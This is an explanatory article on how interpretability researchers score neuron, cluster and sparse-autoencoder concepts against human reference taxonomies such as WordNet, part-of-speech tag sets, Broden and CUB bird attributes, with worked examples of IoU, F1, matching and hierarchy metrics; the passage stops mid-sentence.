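# Judging AI Interpretability Methods Against Human Categories: Which Concept Hierarchy Counts as Correct?

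## What are concept-based explanations, and why are they checked against human categories?

A concept-based explanation describes what happens inside a neural network in terms of concepts that people can name, such as "wheel" or "country name". Such explanations come from interpretability research, which studies how trained AI systems arrive at their outputs. A network's internal states are only numbers, so a researcher who proposes that some part of the network stands for "wheel" needs a way to test the proposal. Researchers usually compare it with categories that people drew up beforehand, such as dictionary entries or photograph labels.

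A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. For example, when the language model Qwen2.5-3B processes the word "dog", each layer produces 2,048 activations for that word. A neuron is a single position in such a list, though in language models the term usually refers to a position in a longer list that each layer computes midway. A neuron fires when its activation is positive.

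Single neurons sometimes correspond to a concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows one that responds to table lamps in a network that classified places. This is rarer in language models. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a single neuron in these models often fires on a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs, which is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. To locate a concept such as "animal", we therefore need a method for finding the right combination.

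### Three ways to get concepts out of a network

The oldest approach is to name the concept first and then look for it. A researcher who suspects that a language model has a concept of animals collects sentences with and without animal words, which form a labelled probe dataset. The researcher runs them through the model and looks for the part whose activations distinguish the two sets. Bau and colleagues did this for image networks, one neuron at a time. They marked the image regions where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% and named the neuron after the concept whose labelled pixels best matched those regions, provided the match passed a threshold. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, can also find concepts represented by combinations of neurons. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes how TCAV trains a linear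 classifier to separate activations on examples of the concept from activations on other examples. The classifier's weights, one per neuron, then represent the concept. Feldhus and Kopf point out that all these tests can find only the concepts researchers choose to look for, so they miss anything else the model has learned.

Clustering reverses the order. The researcher collects the activations for many words, uses an algorithm to group words whose activations are close together, and only then asks what each group has in common. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to BERT, a language model from Google. The team sorted about 210,000 words from news sentences into 1,000 clusters and showed 279 of the clusters to human annotators, who found 243 meaningful. The clusters included separate groups for land animals, sea animals and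 flying animals, a division that does not strictly follow any of the existing category lists available to the team.

In this procedure, the researcher, not the model, chooses the number of clusters and how much text to use. Dalvi and colleagues settled on 1,000 clusters by trial, to avoid both huge and tiny ones, after two standard techniques for picking the number gave unreliable results. Memory limits the amount of text. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, found that clustering by pairwise comparison took 229 gigabytes at 200,000 words and failed on larger sets, and they propose a method that uses fewer computing resources by learning a fixed set of group centres. The naming step can also produce errors. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), a clustering study of models that process program code, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the clusters.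 When given only the symbols without the surrounding code, it named a "<" sign "Opening Bracket", although the sign marked a constraint on a data type.

Much current work uses sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activations as a combination of a few active units out of a large set. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the standard form:

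$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations for one input, and $\mathbf{z}$ is a longer list whose entries are the latents. The function $\sigma$ sets many of the latents to zero, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. The second equation uses the remaining latents to rebuild the activations as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $\mathbf{b}$ to keep both the gap between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the number or total size of the active latents low. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept, so that, for example, one latent fires on animal words and stays at zero elsewhere. To find out what a latent stands for, they commonly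 show a large language model the passages on which that latent fires most strongly and ask for a description.

The researcher also chooses the number of latents, or dictionary size, and this choice affects the result. In a large dictionary, the category "animal" may be split across separate latents for dogs, birds and fish, which is called feature splitting. Or an "animal" latent may exist but not fire on "sparrow" because a more specific "bird" latent fires instead, which is called feature absorption. Partly because large dictionaries are hard to navigate, several teams now train autoencoders whose latents form a hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews these designs. Many aim at something close to an is-a hierarchy, a tree or network of categories in which every member of a lower category also belongs to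 the higher one. For example, a sparrow is a bird, and a bird is an animal. The levels differ in granularity, or how broad or narrow the categories are. The paper also reports that the field has no agreed requirements for what makes such a hierarchy meaningful.

### The lists that researchers check against

A reference taxonomy is a human-made list or tree of categories against which researchers check a method's concepts. They look for a match, meaning a measured overlap between the examples on which a latent or cluster is active and the members of a human category. Researchers often call the taxonomy "ground truth", but that term fits better when evaluators built the test case themselves and so know the right answer. A reference taxonomy doesn't guarantee a right answer, and four of the most widely used ones were created for quite different purposes.

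Most people who want a hierarchy use WordNet. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began it in 1985 to help people search dictionaries by concept instead of alphabetically, and they based its design on theories of how people store words in memory. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) explains that its basic unit is a set of synonyms, such as "board" and "plank", and that is-a links connect the sets. A word x goes under y if native speakers of English accept the sentence "An x is a kind of y". The chain for canary runs through finch, passerine (the order of perching birds), bird and vertebrate to animal. According to *WordNet* (Miller, 1995), the database held more than 90,000 word senses by 1995, in a form meant for computer programs to use.

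Miller and colleagues divided WordNet's nouns among 25 top-level categories and acknowledged how much judgment this took, writing that "different workers make different choices." They made "person" and "animal" separate categories, so a latent that fired on "sparrow", "trout" and "nurse" would look correct as an animal detector to a biologist but partly wrong to an evaluator who scored it against WordNet's "animal".

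Image researchers use WordNet through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose classes are the end points of branches in the WordNet tree. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), for example, presents a method for explaining why an image classifier chose one class over another. It tests the method by comparing each of twelve classes, including "beagle", with increasingly distant classes in the tree. Agreement between the method's scores and distance in the tree counts in the method's favour.

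Concept-based explanations of language models are commonly checked against part-of-speech tags, which label each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Dalvi and colleagues compared their clusters with such tags, and so does *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022). The best-known English set comes from the Penn Treebank, over 4.5 million words that Marcus, Santorini, Marcinkiewicz and their team annotated to support language research and the development of statistical language software. Earlier English tag sets had from 87 to 197 tags. The Penn team cut theirs to 36, largely because rare tags give a statistical program too few examples to learn from, and let annotators give a word two tags when they could not settle on one.

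The Universal Dependencies project, which aims at consistent grammatical annotation across nearly 200 languages, goes further and uses 17 tags. The project says its scheme balances linguistic accuracy, speed of annotation, ease for non-linguists and several other goals, and its core members settle disputes by discussion and vote. Neither scheme helps much with animal words. The Penn scheme gives "sparrow" and "sparrows" different tags, Universal Dependencies tags both as nouns, and both schemes put "sparrow" in the same category as "fence".

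Broden is the exception among the four because Bau and colleagues at MIT assembled it specifically to score the neurons of image networks. Its labels come from five older image collections made for other purposes, which cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials and textures. The team added eleven colour names and merged the labels until each one corresponded to an English word, which left 1,197 concepts. Most images are labelled down to the pixel, so a single pixel in a photograph of a cat can count as "cat", "leg" and "black".

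*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species made to study how computers can tell very similar categories apart. Wah and colleagues took 312 visual attributes, such as belly colour or beak shape, from an online tool for identifying birds, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label every image. They warn that attribute labels like these are more open to error and personal judgment than species names. Klotz and colleagues now use these attributes to score sparse autoencoders.

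### The case for having a reference, and where it is weak

The first reason to check these methods against human categories is that they all return something whatever they are given. A clustering algorithm set to produce 1,000 clusters will do so whether or not they are meaningful, and annotators could find no meaning in 36 of the 279 clusters that Dalvi and colleagues showed them. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder has as many latents as its designer chose. Klotz and colleagues found that even an untrained autoencoder with random weights matches human attributes to some degree, and that larger ones match better. They therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score from the trained one's.

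Scores internal to the method don't show whether its concepts are meaningful either. Reconstruction error measures how much of the activations an autoencoder preserves, not whether any latent means something. Bau and colleagues showed that a layer can keep all its information while its neurons match far fewer human concepts. They applied a random rotation to the activations of a 256-neuron layer in an image network. The rotation is reversible, so a suitably adjusted network would classify every image exactly as before, but the number of distinct Broden concepts that single neurons matched fell by 80%. Klotz and colleagues make a similar point about autoencoders. Of the scores they tried, only their own two, both of which rely on human annotations, reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They were testing their own proposals, but a score that can't distinguish the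 two isn't measuring meaning.

In interpretability, a "meaningful" group is one that is meaningful to a person who wants to understand the model. Dalvi and colleagues define a concept as a group of words that are meaningful, and they count a cluster as uninterpretable if no human can find a connection in it, even though BERT may have picked up a relation that people don't grasp. If human understanding is the standard, the natural test is to ask humans, but that is slow and expensive. Dalvi and colleagues therefore had people annotate only one of BERT's twelve layers, and used existing category lists instead to compare the layers. Klotz and colleagues defend the same substitution, calling human annotations a scalable proxy for human judgment.

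Each of these steps seems sound to me-free inspection except the last, which passes from "people's categories" to "this list".

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "These steps hold up well except the last, which passes from 'people's categories' to 'this list'."]

People have far more categories than any list records. Anybody understands "flying animals", for example, but a cluster that grouped bats with sparrows would score badly against WordNet because it would cut across WordNet's categories of vertebrates. Lee and colleagues similarly note that dogs and cats can be grouped together as pets or separated in a zoological tree, and that each arrangement makes different inferences easy.

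Bau and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own list, Broden, writing that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set". When human raters judged labels for the neurons of one image network, they accepted 71% of the Broden labels at the last layer tested, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. At the first layer, where neurons respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted 37% and 82%. The Broden figure was lower there because the list had too few words for what those neurons detect. A low score at that layer reflected this gap in the list, which no one could have identified from the score alone.

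An evaluator who accepts the need for a reference therefore still has to choose a list, since "sparrow" is a noun in one, a passerine in another and a set of beak shapes and belly colours in a third. The lists also get their authority from different sources. WordNet relies on what native speakers will accept, the universal tags on a committee's vote, and the CUB attributes on a birdwatching tool and the observations of paid online workers. If no list has the authority to settle which is correct, evaluators have to check a model's concepts against something else or find a way to check them without a list.

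## How is a match with a human category scored?

Whichever list of categories an evaluator chooses, they score a match by counting the examples that activate a neuron or latent, those that carry a given human label, and those that do both. Activations vary in strength, so the evaluator must also set a threshold for counting a neuron or latent as active.

### Network Dissection's overlap score

In 2017 Bau and colleagues used the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations as the cut-off and intersection over union (IoU) as the score:

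$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ where neuron $k$ is above its cut-off, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labeled $c$. The numerator counts the pixels in both sets, and the denominator counts those in at least one. Perfect overlap gives 1 and no overlap gives 0.

Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. They compared networks by the number of different concepts that the neurons in a layer detected. ResNet scored higher than three older image networks, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks.

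The threshold is as low as 0.04 largely because of the cut-off. If a neuron marks 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 10% of all pixels, the IoU can't exceed 0.05, even when every marked pixel has the right label. The IoU can therefore be low simply because the concept covers a large area. A neuron's label is also only the best match on the list. For one neuron the method returned "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines", and for another "chequered" where the annotators had written "windows".

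### Precision, recall, F1 and purity

Work on language models and sparse autoencoders often uses F1, which combines two simpler scores. Suppose a probe dataset has 100 words, of which 20 name animals and 12 name plants. Latent A fires on 12 of the animal words and on nothing else. Latent B fires on six of the other animal words and on two words that don't name animals. Let TP (true positives) be the number of animal words on which a latent fires, FP (false positives) the number of other words on which it fires, and FN (false negatives) the number of animal words on which it stays at zero. Then:

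$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the words the latent fires on that are animals, and recall is the share of the animals it fires on. F1 is high only when both are high. The table gives scores for A, B, and the pair, which counts as active when either latent fires. It also includes a latent that fires only on "sparrow" and one that fires on all 32 living things.

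| Latent | Animal words | Other words | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| A and B together | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| "Sparrow" only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Living things | 20 | 12 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

F1 and IoU always rank latents in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Both give the living-things latent a slightly higher score than A, although A never fires on a wrong word.

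Purity, a common score for clusters, is the share of a group's members that carry one label, usually the most frequent one. When that label is "animal", purity equals precision, so A has a purity of 100% and B 75%. The "sparrow" latent also has a purity of 100%, as does any group with a single member. Stanford NLP's online textbook on information retrieval extends purity to a whole clustering. Each cluster takes its most frequent label, and purity is the share of all items whose own label matches their cluster's. An algorithm that put each of the 100 words in its own cluster would therefore score 100%.

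Precision and recall are more informative separately than combined. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) take high precision with low recall as a sign that the model may represent something more specific than the category, such as French nouns when the category is French text. Latent A fits this pattern. Low precision with high recall suggests either a more general concept, as with the living-things latent, or a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

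### Which scores can be trusted?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 scores fall, as they should, when a neuron's description is too narrow or too broad. They took the concept that best described each neuron. In one test they randomly deleted half of the concept's labels, and in the other they added wrong labels until the concept had doubled in size. F1 and IoU passed both tests, as did three scores that use activation strength: correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

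Precision alone never fell when the team added wrong labels, and recall alone fell for only 46% of the neurons when the team deleted correct ones. (The paper swaps the two terms because it treats the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) Accuracy, the share of all examples on which neuron and label agree, failed both tests. In the example above, A is 92% accurate, but a latent that never fires is 80% accurate because most words aren't animals. This problem gets worse as concepts get rarer, and sparse autoencoders are designed so that each latent fires rarely.

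The result counts against the common shortcut of showing people only the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly and asking whether a label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this measures only precision. Bau and colleagues checked their labels this way, with 15 images per neuron, so their raters could not have noticed a label that was too broad. If a neuron fired only on dogs, for example, raters would see only dogs, and the label "animal" would fit every image.

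The team also tested the scores on neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how consistently the right label scored higher than the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU both reached 0.81, and precision alone reached 0.67. Correlation probably does better because turning activations into yes or no discards information, and no single cut-off suits every neuron.

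### How the list and the examples change the score

All these tests start from a label that the evaluators take to be right. Suppose the evaluators add "land animal" to their list of labels, and it covers exactly A's 12 words. A's best F1 rises from 0.75 to 1.0, although neither A nor the model has changed. A looked like an animal latent that misses 40% of the animals, and now it looks like a perfect land-animal latent. Evaluators can use F1 to compare the labels on a list, but not to check whether the list has the right ones.

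The score also depends on which examples are in the probe dataset. Gurnee and colleagues discuss the search for a "politician" neuron. If the other examples are random words, few of them name people, so a neuron for people in general will look like a politician neuron. If all the examples are names of people, the researcher can't tell a politician neuron from one that responds to any political content. Similarly, the living-things latent scores 0.77 for "animal" only because the probe dataset has 12 plant words. If the evaluator replaced them with names of tools, the latent would score 1.0.

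### Scoring several latents together

A and B are each a poor match for "animal" but together reach 0.90. If a model spreads a category over several latents, as in feature splitting, scoring one at a time will understate how much the model represents. One remedy is the k-sparse probe, which Gurnee and colleagues applied to neurons in seven language models. It is a linear classifier that may use at most $k$ of them:

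$$\hat{y} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_{j \in S} w_j z_j + b > 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, and training sets the weights $w_j$ and the offset $b$. Choosing $S$ is hard because a layer with 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion possible sets of three, so researchers usually take shortcuts. They may rank the neurons by the difference between their average activations on animal words and on other words. They may also train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, and repeat with fewer each time. For small $k$, Gurnee and colleagues could also find a set that is provably the best of those left after initial filtering. They measured F1 on examples held out from training.

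The same kind of probe works on latents. With $k = 1$ and A as the chosen latent, it would reach an F1 of 0.75, and with A and B it could reach 0.90. A probe can also give a latent a negative weight. If the autoencoder had a latent for exactly the 12 plant words, a probe could subtract it from the living-things latent and identify every animal, for an F1 of 1.0. Together, the two latents would carry enough information to pick out the animals, but neither would stand for "animal".

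Klotz and colleagues (2026) developed a stricter procedure, which can add latents together but never subtract them. They count a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero. For each human attribute, the procedure builds a small set of latents in four steps:

1. Compare every latent with the examples that carry the attribute, and pick the one with the best score.
2. Remove the examples on which that latent fires, so that only the unexplained ones remain.
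3. Pick the latent that best fits the remaining examples.
4. Stop when a new latent no longer raises the F1 of the whole set, or when the set reaches its maximum size, which is three by default.

In steps 1 and 3, the default score is $F_{0.5}$, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{\beta} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

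In the first round of the example, A scores 0.88, the living-things latent 0.68 and B 0.58, so the procedure picks A. Against the eight animal words that remain, B scores 0.75. The living-things latent scores only 0.29, because most of the words it fires on are no longer in the target set. Adding B raises the F1 of the set from 0.75 to 0.90. In the third round, only the living-things latent fires on the last two animals, but adding it would bring in all the plants and lower the F1 to 0.77 at best, so the procedure stops with A and B.

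The weight on precision matters here because, with ordinary F1, the living-things latent would win the first round by 0.77 to 0.75. No animals would remain unexplained, so the procedure would stop at 0.77. Klotz and colleagues found that $F_{0.5}$ usually gave the best results on real autoencoders. Their procedure also consistently beat matching each attribute with a single latent. Taking the latents with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to be near-duplicates or to add errors. For one autoencoder with 256 latents, the score fell to 0.08 with ten latents chosen this way, while the step-by-step procedure stayed at 0.34.

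The overall matching score is the average F1 over all $n$ attributes:

$$\text{matching score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} F_1\Big(\mathbf{y}_a,\ \bigvee_{l\in S_a}\mathbf{z}^{l}\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_a$ records which examples have attribute $a$, and $\mathbf{z}^l$ records which examples latent $l$ fires on. The set $S_a$ contains the latents chosen for the attribute, and $\bigvee$ means the set counts as active when any of its latents fires.

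### Matches that arise by luck

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by luck. A latent that fires on 12 of the 100 words at random will fire on two or three animals on average. About one such latent in 500 will fire on seven or more, which gives it an F1 of at least 0.44, slightly better than B's. A dictionary of 128 random latents probably contains none this good, but a dictionary of 4,096 should contain about eight.

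Klotz and colleagues correct for this effect by subtracting an untrained autoencoder's score. They saw the effect with both image models they tested, CLIP and DINOv2, across dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. They run the same matching procedure on the trained and untrained autoencoders, so the subtraction also corrects for the extra chances of a match that come from combining latents.

After the correction, the results depended on the type of autoencoder. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, matched bird attributes best at 2,048 latents. The Matryoshka design, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, did best at 256. All the designs scored well below a classifier trained directly on the attribute labels, so the activations held attribute information that the matched latents did not recover.

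### Testing a match by editing the input

A latent can match a category without responding to it. Klotz and colleagues describe a latent that matched "sports ball". The four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, and one had no ball. The latent probably responded to something about tennis, and its score was decent because tennis photographs often contain balls.

To separate such cases, the team made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. For birds, they took a photograph from CUB-200-2011 and had an image generator, FLUX.2, change one feature, such as a solid belly to a striped one, using a second photograph as a guide. They kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs. For everyday scenes, they took photographs from MS-COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object, and had the generator remove one kind of object from each. They did not add objects, because the results would often look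 unrealistic. An automatic classifier flagged about 6,500 of the 9,000 pairs as doubtful, and the team reviewed only 1,488 of those. They rejected 36% of the 2,504 pairs that the classifier passed, mostly because the generator had not removed the object completely. In total, they kept 2,534 of the everyday-scene pairs.

They checked by eye every scene pair they kept, but only the bird pairs that a similar classifier had flagged. When they later looked at a sample of unflagged bird pairs, they rejected about 11%, so some faulty edits remain in the bird set.

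The score for these pairs, called TAPAScore, uses the latents already matched to each attribute. For one pair, the change for the added attribute is

$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}}\hat{z}_i - \max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}} z_i$$

where $I_{\text{add}}$ is the set of latents matched to that attribute, and $z_i$ and $\hat{z}_i$ are 1 or 0 according to whether latent $i$ fires before and after the edit. If no "striped belly" latent fired before the edit and one does afterwards, the change is +1. The same formula gives the change for the removed attribute, which should be −1. TAPAScore is the average change for added attributes minus the average change for removed ones, so its maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes.

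The team then ran their own scores and three older ones on trained autoencoders, an untrained autoencoder and random activations. TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for the last two, and the matching score dropped clearly. The older scores did worse:

- The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are, barely changed on either image collection.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which trains a predictor to link latents with attributes, barely changed on the birds but did fall on the scenes.
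- CKNNA, which measures how well the autoencoder preserves which images are close to each other, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two, which were designed for single latents, because Klotz and colleagues averaged them over all latents in an autoencoder. CKNNA avoids this problem because it describes the whole set of activations, but it measures how well structure is preserved and does not measure meaning.

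On the edited images, a better match can also come with a worse response. For TopK autoencoders on the CLIP bird data, the matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then dropped sharply. On the scenes, matching improved with size for all four designs and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, beyond which TAPAScore fell for three of them. The authors conclude that moderate dictionary sizes give the best trade-off.

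That advice has exceptions. Matryoshka autoencoders on the CLIP scenes responded best at 2,048 latents, and on DINOv2 bird data they kept improving up to the largest sizes. The drop was generally milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP. Across all the CLIP autoencoders, those with better matching scores tended to respond better to the bird edits, but on the scenes the relationship was near zero for the step-by-step procedure and negative for single-latent matching. An evaluator with only matching scores therefore can't tell whether a larger dictionary has made the concepts better or worse.

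Klotz and colleagues say that annotation quality and granularity directly limit the matching score, and that poor annotations also make TAPAScore unreliable because it depends on the matched latents. In one of their examples, the latents matched to "orange upperparts" fired most strongly on four birds with orange feathers. Three of the birds had no such label because the orange was on their undersides, so the latents lost points for detecting a real but coarser concept. In another example, the latents matched to "striped breast" lost points for correctly detecting a bird with visible stripes that the annotators had mislabelled.

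### Comparing directions instead of examples

It is also possible to compare the concepts themselves, without counting the examples on which they fire. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models, which are trained to predict human-labelled concepts first and then to classify the image from those concepts alone. In both cases each concept corresponds to a direction, a list of weights with one entry per activation. Both kinds of model combine their directions using only zero or positive amounts. The set of all points that can be reached in this way is a cone:

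$$\mathcal{C}_D = \Big\{\sum_j \alpha_j \mathbf{d}_j \ :\ \alpha_j \ge 0\Big\}$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of concept $j$. The question is then whether the human concepts' directions lie inside the autoencoder's cone. For each human direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, the authors find the closest mixture of autoencoder directions, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$, with a penalty that favours small mixtures. Coverage is the share of the human directions that these mixtures recover:

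$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \|\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{v}_i\|^2}$$

High coverage doesn't mean that any latent matches a human concept. If one latent's direction lies slightly to the left of "animal" and another's lies slightly to the right, an equal mixture of the two gives "animal" exactly, though neither latent matches it. The paper therefore adds other measures. One checks how closely each latent's direction lines up with a human concept's, and another checks whether the latent and the concept fire on the same images. A third, $R^2$, measures how well all the latents together predict the human concepts' activations.

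The sanity check shows why one measure is not enough. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, an untrained autoencoder had a coverage of 0.87 and a trained one only 0.01. The untrained autoencoder's directions are random and point all over the space, so their cone covers much of it. $R^2$ was sensibly higher for the trained autoencoder, at 0.77 against 0.27. On the bird photographs the gap in $R^2$ was much smaller, at 0.86 against 0.77, so a high $R^2$ there means little without the untrained score for comparison.

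Rocchi and colleagues call the human concepts a "partial sanity check" and say they are not ground truth. A good autoencoder should be able to recover these concepts from a few of its latents, but it may have many others that match nothing on the list, so an unmatched latent isn't necessarily a mistake. Their alignment measures don't fully reflect this, because they average over all the autoencoder's latents, and those with no human counterpart lower the score.

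As they made TopK dictionaries larger, coverage and $R^2$ improved but alignment fell, and they judged that about twice as many latents as activations gave the best balance. Alignment could have fallen partly because some of the extra latents represent something real that isn't on the list.

The reference is also limited by its sources. For birds, the team kept 168 of the 312 CUB attributes. For ImageNet, they used 3,545 concepts annotated by an AI system, so the supposedly human reference is partly a model's work. Like F1, the method treats every concept as separate. It would include "land animal" and "animal" as two unrelated directions, although every land animal is an animal.

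## How is a whole hierarchy compared with a reference?

A flat list of categories can only be used to claim that an example belongs to a category. An is-a hierarchy also includes claims about how the categories relate, such as that every bird is an animal and no bird is a fish. F1 and IoU don't measure these relations. One latent could match "bird" well and another could match "animal" well, even though the animal latent stayed at zero on half the birds. To detect this, an evaluator must also score the links between categories.

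### Scoring the links

A direct link between a category and the one just above it is an edge. Let $E_M$ be the set of edges in the model's hierarchy and $E_R$ the set in the reference. Then:

$$\text{edge precision} = \frac{|E_M\cap E_R|}{|E_M|}, \qquad \text{edge recall} = \frac{|E_M\cap E_R|}{|E_R|}$$

SemEval-2016 Task 13, a contest for programs that build taxonomies from text, scored entries on their edges in this way. The ancestor versions use the same formulas but count every pair in which one category lies anywhere above another, so "a robin is an animal" counts as well as "a robin is a bird". Dellschaft and Staab argued in 2006 that a mistake near the top of a hierarchy should lower the score more than one near the bottom. Counting ancestor pairs has this effect, because misplacing a category also misplaces everything beneath it.

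Suppose the reference puts robin and penguin under "bird", salmon and shark under "fish", and both groups under "animal". This hierarchy has six edges and ten ancestor pairs. There are ten pairs because each of the four species has two categories above it, and "bird" and "fish" have one each. A model's groups have no names, so the evaluator first matches each group to the reference category it overlaps most. The table shows the scores of a model that puts penguin with salmon and shark, and of two models that make other mistakes.

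| Model's hierarchy | Edge precision | Edge recall | Ancestor precision | Ancestor recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin grouped with salmon and shark | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Fish" placed under "bird" | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| All four species directly under "animal" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The penguin model gets five of six edges and nine of ten ancestor pairs right. The model that puts "fish" under "bird" has the same edge score but lower ancestor precision, because it also makes salmon and shark birds. Edge scores also penalize a missing level heavily. The model with no bird or fish groups contains no false link, yet none of its edges is in the reference. Its ancestor precision is perfect, but its ancestor recall is only 0.40 because it lacks every pair that involves those groups.

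The penguin model would score 1.0 on every measure if the evaluator's reference tree instead sorted the same animals by habitat, with robin under "land animal" and the other three under "sea animal". These scores can't show whether ancestry or habitat is the right basis for the tree.

### A geometric test on language models

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for WordNet's is-a links in a language model's vectors. At its last layer, the model turns the text so far into one vector. It also has a fixed vector, called an unembedding, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A token is more likely to come next if its unembedding has a larger dot product with the text vector. The dot product grows as two vectors point more nearly the same way and is zero when they are at right angles.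 The team first rescaled the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening.

They then asked what a vector for "animal" would have to do. Adding it to the text vector should make animal words more likely, but it should not favour birds over mammals, or it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "bird". They prove that a vector with this property must satisfy

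$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}}-\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}})=0$$

and likewise for every other is-a link. In other words, the "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a piece at right angles to it.

The team estimated a vector for each of 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, using the unembeddings of each category's words in Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. When they estimated a vector from 70% of a category's words, the remaining words aligned with it and random words did not. Moving the text vector from "plant" towards "animal" raised the odds of an animal word over a plant word by a factor of about 170. The odds of a reptile word over a mammal word barely changed on average, although for individual pairs of words they typically rose or fell by a factor of about three.

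To test for right angles, the team computed the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between child and parent. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 at a right angle. It was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy. Categories close to each other in WordNet, such as "bird" and "mammal", also had similar vectors. This similarity between siblings disappeared when the team shuffled the unembeddings among the words.

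These results cover only the last layer and categories whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the earlier method therefore can't handle a link such as "Babe Ruth is a baseball player", and proposes a method that works in the intermediate layers.

### Does any hierarchy pass?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, applied the same code to categories that should fail. The vector for "joy" was at right angles to the one for "sadness", although opposites ought to point in opposing directions. Five nonsense categories, each made of roughly 100 random objects, gave the same pattern. Animal categories also gave it when random numbers replaced the trained unembeddings.

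Part of the explanation is that random vectors with many entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random vectors with $n$ entries averages 0 with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 entries. Whitening makes the unembeddings even closer to perpendicular.

The critique also shows how an invented hierarchy can satisfy the prediction exactly. Take six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a by itself a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, then

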